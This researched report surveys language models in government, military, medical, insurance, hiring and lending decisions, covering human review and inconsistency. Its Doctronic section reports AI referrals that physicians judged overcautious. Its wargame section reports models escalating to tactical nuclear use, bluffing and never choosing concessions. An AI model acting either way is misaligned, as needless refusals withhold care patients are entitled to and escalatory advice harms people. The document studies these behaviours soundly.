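The tool can draft a ruling in five minutes, while a referee working alone takes from ten minutes to several hours. Reviewing the draft adds 10 to 30 minutes, so the tool could save hours on a complicated appeal but no time on a simple one. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the state would get the savings it wanted only if the review was "very cursory". Amy Perez, who had overseen unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, thought the system could be worthwhile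 if claimants got paid faster and referees had enough time for a thorough review. She also thought states should deploy such tools only after showing that they were at least as good as a person.

The tool can be used without the claimant's consent, whereas both sides must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. The claimant here also has no other way to get the money. A claimant who loses can go to court, but Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that the court cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. If the tool invents a fact and the referee signs the draft, a judge may be unable to reverse the decision.

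In March 2026 the agency planned to start using the tool "in the coming weeks", but it is hard to establish whether it did. The clearest sign of a launch is *Wrong answers, faster*, an undated opinion column in The Nevada Independent by Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant. Driscoll wrote that the agency "has rolled out" the tool, but gave no launch date, number of cases or results. Most of his figures also appear in the March article, so he may have treated the announcement as the launch. The tool may be in service, but its accuracy on live appeals is unknown.

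In 2025 the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation entered the project for an award from the association of state chief information officers. Its entry, *Transforming Public Service*, described the implementation as successful and credited the tool with cutting decision times by up to 75% and restoring benefits to eligible Nevadans sooner. At that point the tool had not decided any live appeals, so the 75% must have come from tests or projections.

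The agency had also cleared most of the backlog of 40,000 without a language model before the tool was ready. Sewell put the backlog at under 5,000 in September 2024, while Driscoll counted more than 10,000 outstanding appeals that summer. The agency still continued the project, and its total price had reached $2.6 million by March 2026. It abandoned a separate plan to use AI for invoices because the benefits had not materialised.

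### Asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, gives language models a smaller role but uses them on far more cases. It has two tools, neither of which recommends an outcome. One summarises the transcript of an asylum seeker's interview, which can be 50 pages or more. The other is a chat-style search assistant that finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a large language model. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The group is a digital rights organisation that wants AI banned from immigration decisions.

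The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots of a transcript summary tool and a search tool between May and December 2024. Caseworkers with the summaries logged 334 cases, and a comparison group without them logged 95. Those with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case, mostly while caseworkers were writing decisions. Caseworkers reported all these times themselves, and the evaluators had not chosen the offices to be representative.

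Before caseworkers saw any summaries, specialists checked every one and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation found that a similar proportion of decisions passed quality checks with these screened summaries as without the tool. In ordinary use nobody screens the summaries first, and the pilot didn't test what happens when a caseworker receives an inaccurate or incomplete one.

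The pilot also found that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Critics often cite this figure, but it represents only about six of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey. None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but this is also weak evidence about over-reliance, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

The search tool went to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and the summariser became operational on 27 April 2026. In Home Office checks between April and July that year, specialists assessed 203 summaries and failed 45 (22%). They examined 56 at a second stage and failed 30, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the second stage is the better test, about 15% of the 203 summaries were unfit for use.

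Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the Home Office may not have measured the same thing. A summary now fails if specialists find it not useful for getting oriented in a case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that specialists also score whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low score on this measure does not make the summary fail. This is strange, since the tool's purpose is to select facts. The real share of bad summaries could therefore be higher than 22%, but the sample is too small and too poorly described to show whether it is.

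Open Rights Group estimates that the Home Office handled about 70,000 cases in those four months. If that is right, the Home Office checked 0.3% of the summaries. Caseworkers can also report errors to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports over four months. Even if the estimate is several times too high, a failure rate of 15% would mean thousands of bad summaries, most of which caseworkers evidently either don't notice or don't report.

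The search tool now gets less scrutiny than the summariser. In April, Alex Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that specialists were still testing the search tool. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

The Home Office's main reply is that trained caseworkers make the decisions and must read all the evidence. Illingworth sees a contradiction, because the 23 minutes saved came from reviewing the transcript, so the tool seems to save time only if people read less of it. But someone who already knows the outline of a claim can read 50 pages faster without skipping any, and the Home Office designed the summary partly to help caseworkers return to a case they had set aside. The pilot measured only how long caseworkers took, so it doesn't show whether they read faster or skipped pages. The summaries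 in the pilot also had no references to the transcript, which made checking a particular statement slower.

The tools have not visibly sped up the asylum system so far. Open Rights Group found that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. The figures suggest that reading time was not the main cause of delay, but they aren't evidence that the summariser slows decisions, because staffing, policy and the mix of claims could all explain the change.

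Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview, but not the summary, which they never see. Turley confirmed in August that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them about the AI. A legal opinion paid for by the Open Rights Group concluded in March that the practice is likely to be unlawful, but no court has endorsed that opinion. The borders inspectorate may look into the tools next year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspectorate had already found one of the tools uneven in effectiveness and reliability.

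### Police and prosecution files in England and Wales

The Crown Prosecution Service and the courts service have listed their summarising tools in the British government's public register of algorithms, but the Home Office has not listed its asylum tools. Outsiders can learn from an entry that a tool exists, but not how often prosecutors rely on incomplete summaries.

Police use has already led to one public failure. West Midlands Police gave local officials intelligence for a decision on whether to bar supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match in Birmingham in November 2025. The intelligence mentioned an earlier match against West Ham that never took place. In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the error came from Microsoft's Copilot. He had first blamed a Google search. Like the federal judges who didn't know what their clerks used,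 he answered for a document without knowing how his staff had produced it.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and documentaries, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, helped choose them. According to court filings that became public in March 2026, the staff pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They told ChatGPT to begin its answer with yes or no and keep it within 120 characters.

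Former DOGE staff said in videotaped testimony that they had used ChatGPT to cut spending on programmes that were "not for the benefit of humankind". One such programme was a documentary about violence against women during the Holocaust, according to a columnist in The Nevada Independent. The New York Times reported that ChatGPT had also linked a museum's new heating and ventilation system to diversity, on the grounds that better-preserved collections would serve diverse audiences.

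The prompt explains much of this. Almost any humanities project relates "at all" to diversity, so a model that takes the question literally will very often answer yes. The staff didn't define the term, and a one-paragraph description gave the model little information. A stronger model would probably have made fewer absurd connections, but it would still have been classifying projects by topic when the decision was whether to take away someone's funding.

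In July 2025, before the details of the prompt became public, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal court in Manhattan issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that preserves the existing situation while a case continues, for a group of writers who had lost their grants. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the viewpoints it associated with them. Her reasoning concerned the government's motive, so it would also have applied if officials had read every application themselves.

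The effort to cut grants connected with diversity was deliberate, so those cancellations were not an unintended consequence. The cancellation of the grant for the ventilation system is more likely to have been one, since it is hard to believe that anyone set out to cancel it. This use was also almost entirely informal, and without the lawsuit the prompt would probably never have become public.

### Albania's AI minister

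In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, a virtual assistant, as minister for artificial intelligence. Albania's information society agency developed Diella with Microsoft. Rama promised that Diella would take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption.

The appointment gave Diella less power than the title suggests. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and he said it would take over tender decisions gradually. The only work Diella was known to have done by then was helping people obtain documents through the government's online portal. The government didn't explain who would oversee Diella's decisions or how it would prevent tampering. These omissions became more worrying in December 2025, when prosecutors investigating rigged tenders had the head of the agency that developed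 Diella placed under house arrest. Even if Diella scored bids impartially, officials could still steer a contract to a favoured company by writing the tender's requirements to suit it.

### What US federal inventories can reveal

US federal agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, which are the closest thing to a complete count. In December 2024 they reported just over 1,700 uses and classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety, a label since replaced by "high-impact".

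Those lists don't reliably separate language models from other AI, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted generative AI uses in the inventories of 11 agencies. It found 282 in 2024, up from 32 the year before. That was about a quarter of the 1,110 AI uses in the 2024 inventories. If the same share applied to the 227 sensitive uses, roughly 60 would have involved generative AI.

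The true number at the end of 2024 was probably lower, because agencies often used generative AI for internal work such as writing and finding information, while many of the sensitive uses were older kinds of AI, such as face matching and medical image analysis. A few dozen is a reasonable but rough guess. The count is also two years old, and the category, which had grown ninefold in a year, has very likely kept growing.

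The inventories also leave out informal use like that behind the humanities grants. The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory, so the evidence on military use comes mainly from journalists and official statements.

### Targeting and planning in the armed forces

The best-documented American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used image recognition to find objects in drone footage. Maven now combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, and lets staff manage possible targets on a shared map. Language models are a recent addition to it.

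In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets for the American strikes on Iran, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. It is unclear how much of this Claude did and how much the older software around it did. If Claude only summarised intelligence reports, its likely errors are omissions and misreadings, as with the asylum summaries, but if it also ranked the targets, it influenced which places were hit first.

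Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, confirmed the same month that his forces were using advanced AI tools to sift through data. He added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the policy covers weapons that select and attack targets, not software that recommends targets to a person, and it doesn't specify how closely a commander must examine a recommendation.

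Officially, a human commander approves each strike, so the software's role resembles draft with sign-off. We don't know how much of the underlying evidence the commander sees. Cooper said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Staff could use the saved time to check each target, which could reduce mistakes and civilian deaths, or they could use it to strike more targets. It isn't clear from public statements which has happened, and outsiders can't sample the decisions afterwards as they could with benefit appeals.

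The armed forces are also trying language models in planning. In March 2025 the Pentagon's innovation unit gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a system to help commands in Europe and the Pacific draft and compare plans and run war games. Thunderforge is less directly involved in the use of force than Maven, but plans determine which options a commander can choose from.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and ordering agencies to phase out its products, so the models used in Maven may have changed since the Iran strikes.

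### Wargames and escalation

Researchers have let language models run countries in simulated crises to find out what the models would do if they had more authority. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues. They created eight fictional nations and had the same model play all of them. On each of 14 turns, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from opening negotiations to launching a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. Some runs began with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with no crisis.

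The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a base version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. All five escalated at times, even when the scenario started peacefully, and often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their arsenals, which led to more conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came disproportionately from the base model, whose stated reason was sometimes just that it had the weapons. All five models are now too outdated for serious work, so the study is useful mainly as history and for its method.

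Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used much newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), though all three have since been surpassed. Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had them play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally made an action more severe than the player had chosen.

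In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. The models bluffed, assessed whether their opponents were bluffing, and often responded to threats by escalating. No model used any of the ladder's eight options for backing down, which ranged from small concessions to surrender. The models de-escalated only by reducing the level of violence.

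The 95% figure, which attracted most of the attention, is probably the least informative result because it depends heavily on the game. Telling a player to lead a nuclear power in a struggle over vital interests, and offering a long menu of nuclear options, is a strong hint that this is a story about nuclear war. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may well treat it as fiction or as a contest to win. Human players have also used nuclear weapons in wargames, but Payne had none play the same scenarios, so there is no way to know whether 95% is high.

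In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on much of the overall response but differed significantly on particular actions. These results are a reason not to assume that models are uniquely warlike or that they can stand in for experts.

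Simulations are better at showing what changes a model's behaviour, because the conditions being compared share the same artificial setting. Payne's most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents took advantage of it. When the side that was behind at the deadline would lose, it escalated sharply, sometimes to the edge of all-out nuclear war. There were only 21 games, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, and newer models may behave differently. But an armed force that tested a planning model only in open-ended exercises could conclude that it was cautious, and then get quite different advice from it in a crisis with an ultimatum about to expire.

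## Use in medicine, insurance, hiring and lending

In medicine, insurance, hiring and lending, software sometimes acts on a case before a person looks at it, though it is often unclear whether the software is a language model. Utah has the best-documented examples because the state publishes its agreements with the companies involved.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can exempt a company from a state rule to learn whether the rule should change. An exemption lasts up to 12 months and can be extended twice. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began using one to let an AI system diagnose acne and prescribe treatment for it. Nolla says this is the first time a US state regulator has let AI issue initial prescriptions.

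An adult in Utah downloads the app, verifies their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The system is allowed to treat only milder acne, and only with topical medicines from a pre-approved list. Patients check in every week, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

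Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physicians would review the prescriptions in three stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of them:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.

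2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.

3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involved a side effect or an escalation to a clinician.

Some early reports described the last check as a weekly sample. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

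Given the minimum length of each stage, the earliest the system could have issued a prescription before a physician saw it was 2 November, and the third stage cannot begin before 28 December. Sampled review of acne prescriptions is therefore still only planned as of early December 2026.

The safety targets are less demanding than they sound. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Serious reactions to acne creams are much rarer than that, so Nolla would probably meet this target even if the system often chose the wrong cream. The 95% target is more informative, but physicians may be more inclined to agree with a plausible prescription if they read it before examining the patient's photographs.

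A 10% sample can also miss many errors. Suppose the system issues 500 prescriptions a month and 1% of them are wrong. The physician would review 50 and have about a 60% chance of finding no errors. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but it won't catch a missed diagnosis that the patient doesn't notice.

It is unclear how much of Nolla's system is a language model. The face scan requires image analysis, which other kinds of AI have done for years. Acne is also a low-stakes condition, which is partly why the company chose it. The pilot matters more for its three-stage method, which the state could also use for more serious conditions.

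The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability, in its terms of service or elsewhere, for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. A licensed physician's name goes on every prescription in these pilots. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the physician may approve a refill "directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system", so in the later stages the named prescriber may never have seen the case.

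### Renewing prescriptions with Doctronic

Utah's older programme, with a company called Doctronic, is better evidence about language models. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to tell patients they are dealing with generative AI. For $4, the system renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days from a list of about 190 common drugs. It checks for new side effects, allergies and drug interactions, and asks whether the medicine is still working. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

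Doctronic's pilot also has three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. According to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a clinician reviews each prescription soon after the system issues it in the second phase, and clinicians check only a random sample in the third. The company's account, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, is that it samples 10% of cases from the second phase onwards. The difference matters because, under the company's version, 90% of renewals would go unreviewed once the first phase ended.

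The state has since made it harder to leave the first phase. Originally, Doctronic could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications requires its own 250, so a good record with blood pressure pills no longer counts towards antidepressants. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

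The company published results for the first five months in May 2026. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

- The system recommended renewal in 72. The first physician to review these agreed in about 65 and wanted more information in the other seven.
- A second physician looked at those seven and usually sided with the system, which left about two renewals that neither physician would have authorised on the information available.
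- The system referred the remaining 28 to a physician. Reviewers thought that about nine of these referrals were overcautious.

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable" and noted that at least one of two physicians supported 97% of the recommended renewals. The first reviewers' 91% is the fairer figure, because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If someone had also double-checked the 65 approvals, they might have objected to a few.

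Physicians disagree with one another about renewals, so the 91% figure does not mean that the system is wrong 9% of the time. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for its medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That is the right comparison, and the state expects companies in its pilots to publish it. The evidence is still thin because the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent evaluation.

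Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure came from urgent care cases, and treating those is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months, so the lower figure from the pilot doesn't mean that the system got worse.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that reviewers rated the risk in the early disagreements from none to "minor-to-moderate", and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident about three months in. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

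Physicians' groups object mainly to the phases after the first. The American College of Physicians argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The board complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but it doesn't help to justify the next two.

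Continuity of care is another weak point. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the doctor who first prescribed a drug gets no alert when Doctronic renews it, and that the company leaves it to patients to tell that doctor. The renewal does appear in a national medication database that many record systems can read. Doctronic receives information from patients' records less consistently. In May the state considered whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Without the record, the system relies heavily on what patients say, and a patient may not know that their last kidney test was abnormal.

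Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since many referrals were overcautious. That would spare some patients a telehealth appointment, but the agreement rates from the first five months would apply only to the version the physicians reviewed.

Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after launch, when Fierce Healthcare wrote about it. Its agreement ran to October 2026, and any extension required a new state decision. The wider programme is growing. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, counted three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

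The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah can waive only its own rules, so these pilots also depend on federal regulators not intervening. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### Prior authorisation in health insurance

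Many American insurers pay for certain treatments only if they agree in advance that the patient needs them, a step known as prior authorisation. The doctor's office sends a request with diagnosis codes and clinical notes. The insurer compares these with its coverage criteria, and software may approve a straightforward request at once. A nurse usually reviews the rest and passes doubtful requests to a physician at the insurer, who can refuse them. The patient's doctor can then send more information or appeal.

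A language model could find the relevant facts in 80 pages of notes, match them to the criteria, or draft the refusal letter. Finding the facts carries the same risk of omissions as summarising an asylum interview.

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, required very little prior authorisation until January 2026, when the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began. This six-year trial runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a limited set of services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. A technology company handles the requests in each state. Doctors can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and face a review before Medicare pays.

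The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the programme, lets these companies use AI to review requests, which can speed up approvals, but requires a licensed clinician to make any decision that a service doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse more requests. The agency adjusts their payments for quality and lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on how thoroughly the companies' clinicians review the refusals that the software suggests.

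The agency's description of WISeR refers to AI and machine learning in general, which could mean either a language model or a program that compares billing codes with a list. Companies in this market advertise generative AI, so some use of language models is likely, but this isn't enough evidence to count WISeR as a language model deciding claims.

In 2025 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, reported that 84% of 93 health insurers surveyed in 16 states used AI or machine learning in some way. That figure includes fraud detection and customer service as well as decisions about care.

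The best-known lawsuits concern older tools. Families sued UnitedHealth in 2023 over nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with past patients. Cigna faced lawsuits over a system that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and tests. ProPublica had reported that Cigna's doctors signed off on the resulting claim denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Neither tool is a language model, so the cases can't show how often language models get such decisions wrong. But the Cigna report suggests that human sign-off may involve little review, whichever technology drafts the decision.

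Some states have made the clinician's role a legal requirement. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any refusal based on medical necessity. As in WISeR, software can approve a request by itself but not refuse one. In Utah's prescription pilots, the system can likewise eventually renew a drug by itself but must refer doubtful cases to a physician. This rule protects patients much better in insurance, where a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, than in prescribing, where a mistaken renewal can harm the patient.

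### Between a job application and a rejection

Most large employers receive applications through an applicant tracking system, a database that stores them and records each candidate's progress. The first filter is often a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone who lacks a work permit. Next, a language model can compare each résumé with the job description and give the recruiter a score, a ranking or a short summary. The recruiter then opens some applications and invites a few people to interview.

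When a model ranks job applicants, some can be rejected without anyone choosing to reject them. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads from the top of the ranking until she has ten good candidates, which takes 60 applications. The other 940 people are rejected when the job closes because the model ranked them too low for the recruiter to reach. The employer can still truthfully say that a human made every hiring decision.

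The most useful survey is a 2025 study of hiring by the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional body, which asked about 2,000 human resources professionals. Of these, 43% said their organisation used AI in human resources. About half of those organisations used it for recruiting, and 44% of that group used it to screen résumés, or roughly one employer in ten overall. Many more used it to write job descriptions.

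That estimate could be too high or too low. The question covered AI of any kind, including older software that matches keywords. The answers also depended on human resources staff knowing what their software does, and probably left out managers who paste résumés into a chatbot. Adoption has very likely risen since, and large employers, which receive the most applications, are more likely than small ones to use these tools, so the share of applicants who face AI screening could be well above one in ten. Companies that sell résumé advice publish much higher figures for employers, usually from online panels with little explanation of who took part.

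No reliable figure exists for how many employers read the applications that a model ranks low. Employers could check what they are missing at little expense by having a recruiter read a random 50 of these applications each month without seeing the scores, but few have an incentive to do so. Under the federal hiring guidance described earlier, an official should review the entire application package, but the guidance doesn't bind private employers.

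### The Workday and Eightfold lawsuits

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make it directly liable for discrimination.

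In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Her order did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. That number includes applications that recruiters read and rejected themselves.

The case concerns Workday's tools for matching candidates to jobs, one of which extracts skills from an application and compares them with those in the job posting. In July 2025 Lin added HiredScore to the case, a ranking product from a company that Workday had bought the year before. Mobley's applications go back to 2017, long before employers could buy a modern language model, so even a complete victory for him would be weak evidence of how such models treat older applicants. But it could make the sellers of language models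 liable for how their screening tools treat people.

The case against Eightfold involves language models more directly. The company scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they fit a job. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued it in a California state court in January 2026. They allege that the scores rely partly on a proprietary large language model and on personal data that applicants never supplied. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses only data that candidates share or its customers provide.

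Kistler and Bhaumik argue that an Eightfold score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law written with credit bureaus in mind, so they do not need to prove bias. If they are right, applicants would be entitled to know about the report, see it and dispute mistakes in it. Rejected applicants now mostly have no way to find out that a model scored them. The argument would apply equally to a score from a much simpler program, so the court might never need to examine the model.

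### Lending and the duty to give reasons

Lenders automated decisions long before employers did. Upstart, an American lending platform, reports that over 90% of its loans involve no human from application to approval. Its machine-learning model estimates the risk of default from a fixed list of inputs, so it is more like SCHUFA's credit score than a chatbot.

Language models appear to account for a minority of AI uses in British finance. In a 2024 survey of 118 financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, large general-purpose models, the category that includes language models, made up 17% of all AI uses. Firms described only 2% of all AI uses as fully autonomous. The figures cover insurance and investment as well as loans. They are two years old, so current use is probably higher.

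Lenders are cautious partly because they have a legal duty that American employers don't. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the main specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, the lender can't just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and the reasons it gives must describe the factors it actually considered.

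With a conventional scoring model, a lender can find the reasons for a score by changing one input at a time and recalculating. This might show that a high card balance lowered the score by 40 points and a short credit history lowered it by 15. A language model that reads a free-text application can also list reasons, but the list is itself generated text and may not match what drove the recommendation. The lender could rerun the application with one fact altered, but a long document contains hundreds of facts, and some of the variation between runs may be random.

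The duty to give reasons for refusing a loan still lets lenders use language models, but pushes them to do so for work around the decision, such as reading payslips, summarising a small firm's accounts or turning a scoring model's output into a readable letter. Errors in this work can still decide the outcome. If a language model misreads a monthly income of $5,200 as $2,500, a scoring model that works correctly will refuse the loan, and the letter will accurately give insufficient income as the reason. The applicant can then dispute that specific reason, whereas a job applicant rejected over a similarly misread résumé would normally get no reason.

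### Which decisions take effect without a person

Doctronic's first phase and Nolla's first stage both count as draft with sign-off. Nolla's second stage falls between that category and decision with sampled review, because the prescription takes effect at once but a physician later reviews every case. Nolla would reach decision with sampled review only in its third stage. Doctronic would reach it in its second phase according to the company, but in its third according to the state.

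When WISeR's software recommends refusing a request, the refusal is a draft that a person signs off on. If a company lets software approve a request by itself, that approval is fully automated, though the software may not be a language model. Upstart's approvals are also fully automated, but it doesn't use a language model to make them.

When a model ranks a job application so low that no recruiter opens it, the rejection is fully automated. Hiring is the most likely place for language models to be making large numbers of fully automated high-stakes decisions today. There is also less evidence about this use than about any other, because employers don't have to count the applications nobody read.

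## Whether the same case gets the same answer

A language model can decide the same case differently on different occasions. The institution using it will rarely notice, because it normally runs each case only once. This inconsistency comes in four kinds:

- Between runs. The model receives exactly the same text twice and reaches different outcomes.
- Between wordings. The facts stay the same, but someone phrases them differently or lists them in another order.
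- Between models. One official uses Claude and another uses Gemini.
- Between versions. The supplier replaces a model with a newer one.

### Why identical text can produce different answers

The randomness in a model's replies comes from sampling, the step in which the software draws each token according to the probabilities the model calculated. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token.

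Suppose the next word in a draft ruling must be "granted" or "refused", and the odds are 9 to 1 for "granted". The software raises these odds to the power of 1 divided by the temperature. At temperature 1 they stay at 9 to 1, so the draft grants the claim 90% of the time. At 0.5 they become 81 to 1, or about 99%, and at 2 they fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token.

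A low temperature makes outcomes more uniform without making them better justified. If "granted" had a probability of only 51%, a model at temperature zero would still choose it every time, and the record wouldn't show how close the decision was. Users also can't always set the temperature themselves. OpenAI fixed it at 1 for GPT-5, for example.

Language models often give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should make the replies identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first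 and then adds 0.1. A provider's server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of additions inside the model. A claimant's result can therefore depend on how busy the service was.

These differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix made the software slower, and work that had taken a smaller model 26 seconds took 42. An agency that runs its own model could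 accept the slowdown, but one that rents a model from a provider usually can't make the change itself.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that inconsistency is worse in models that reason at length before answering, because a small early difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

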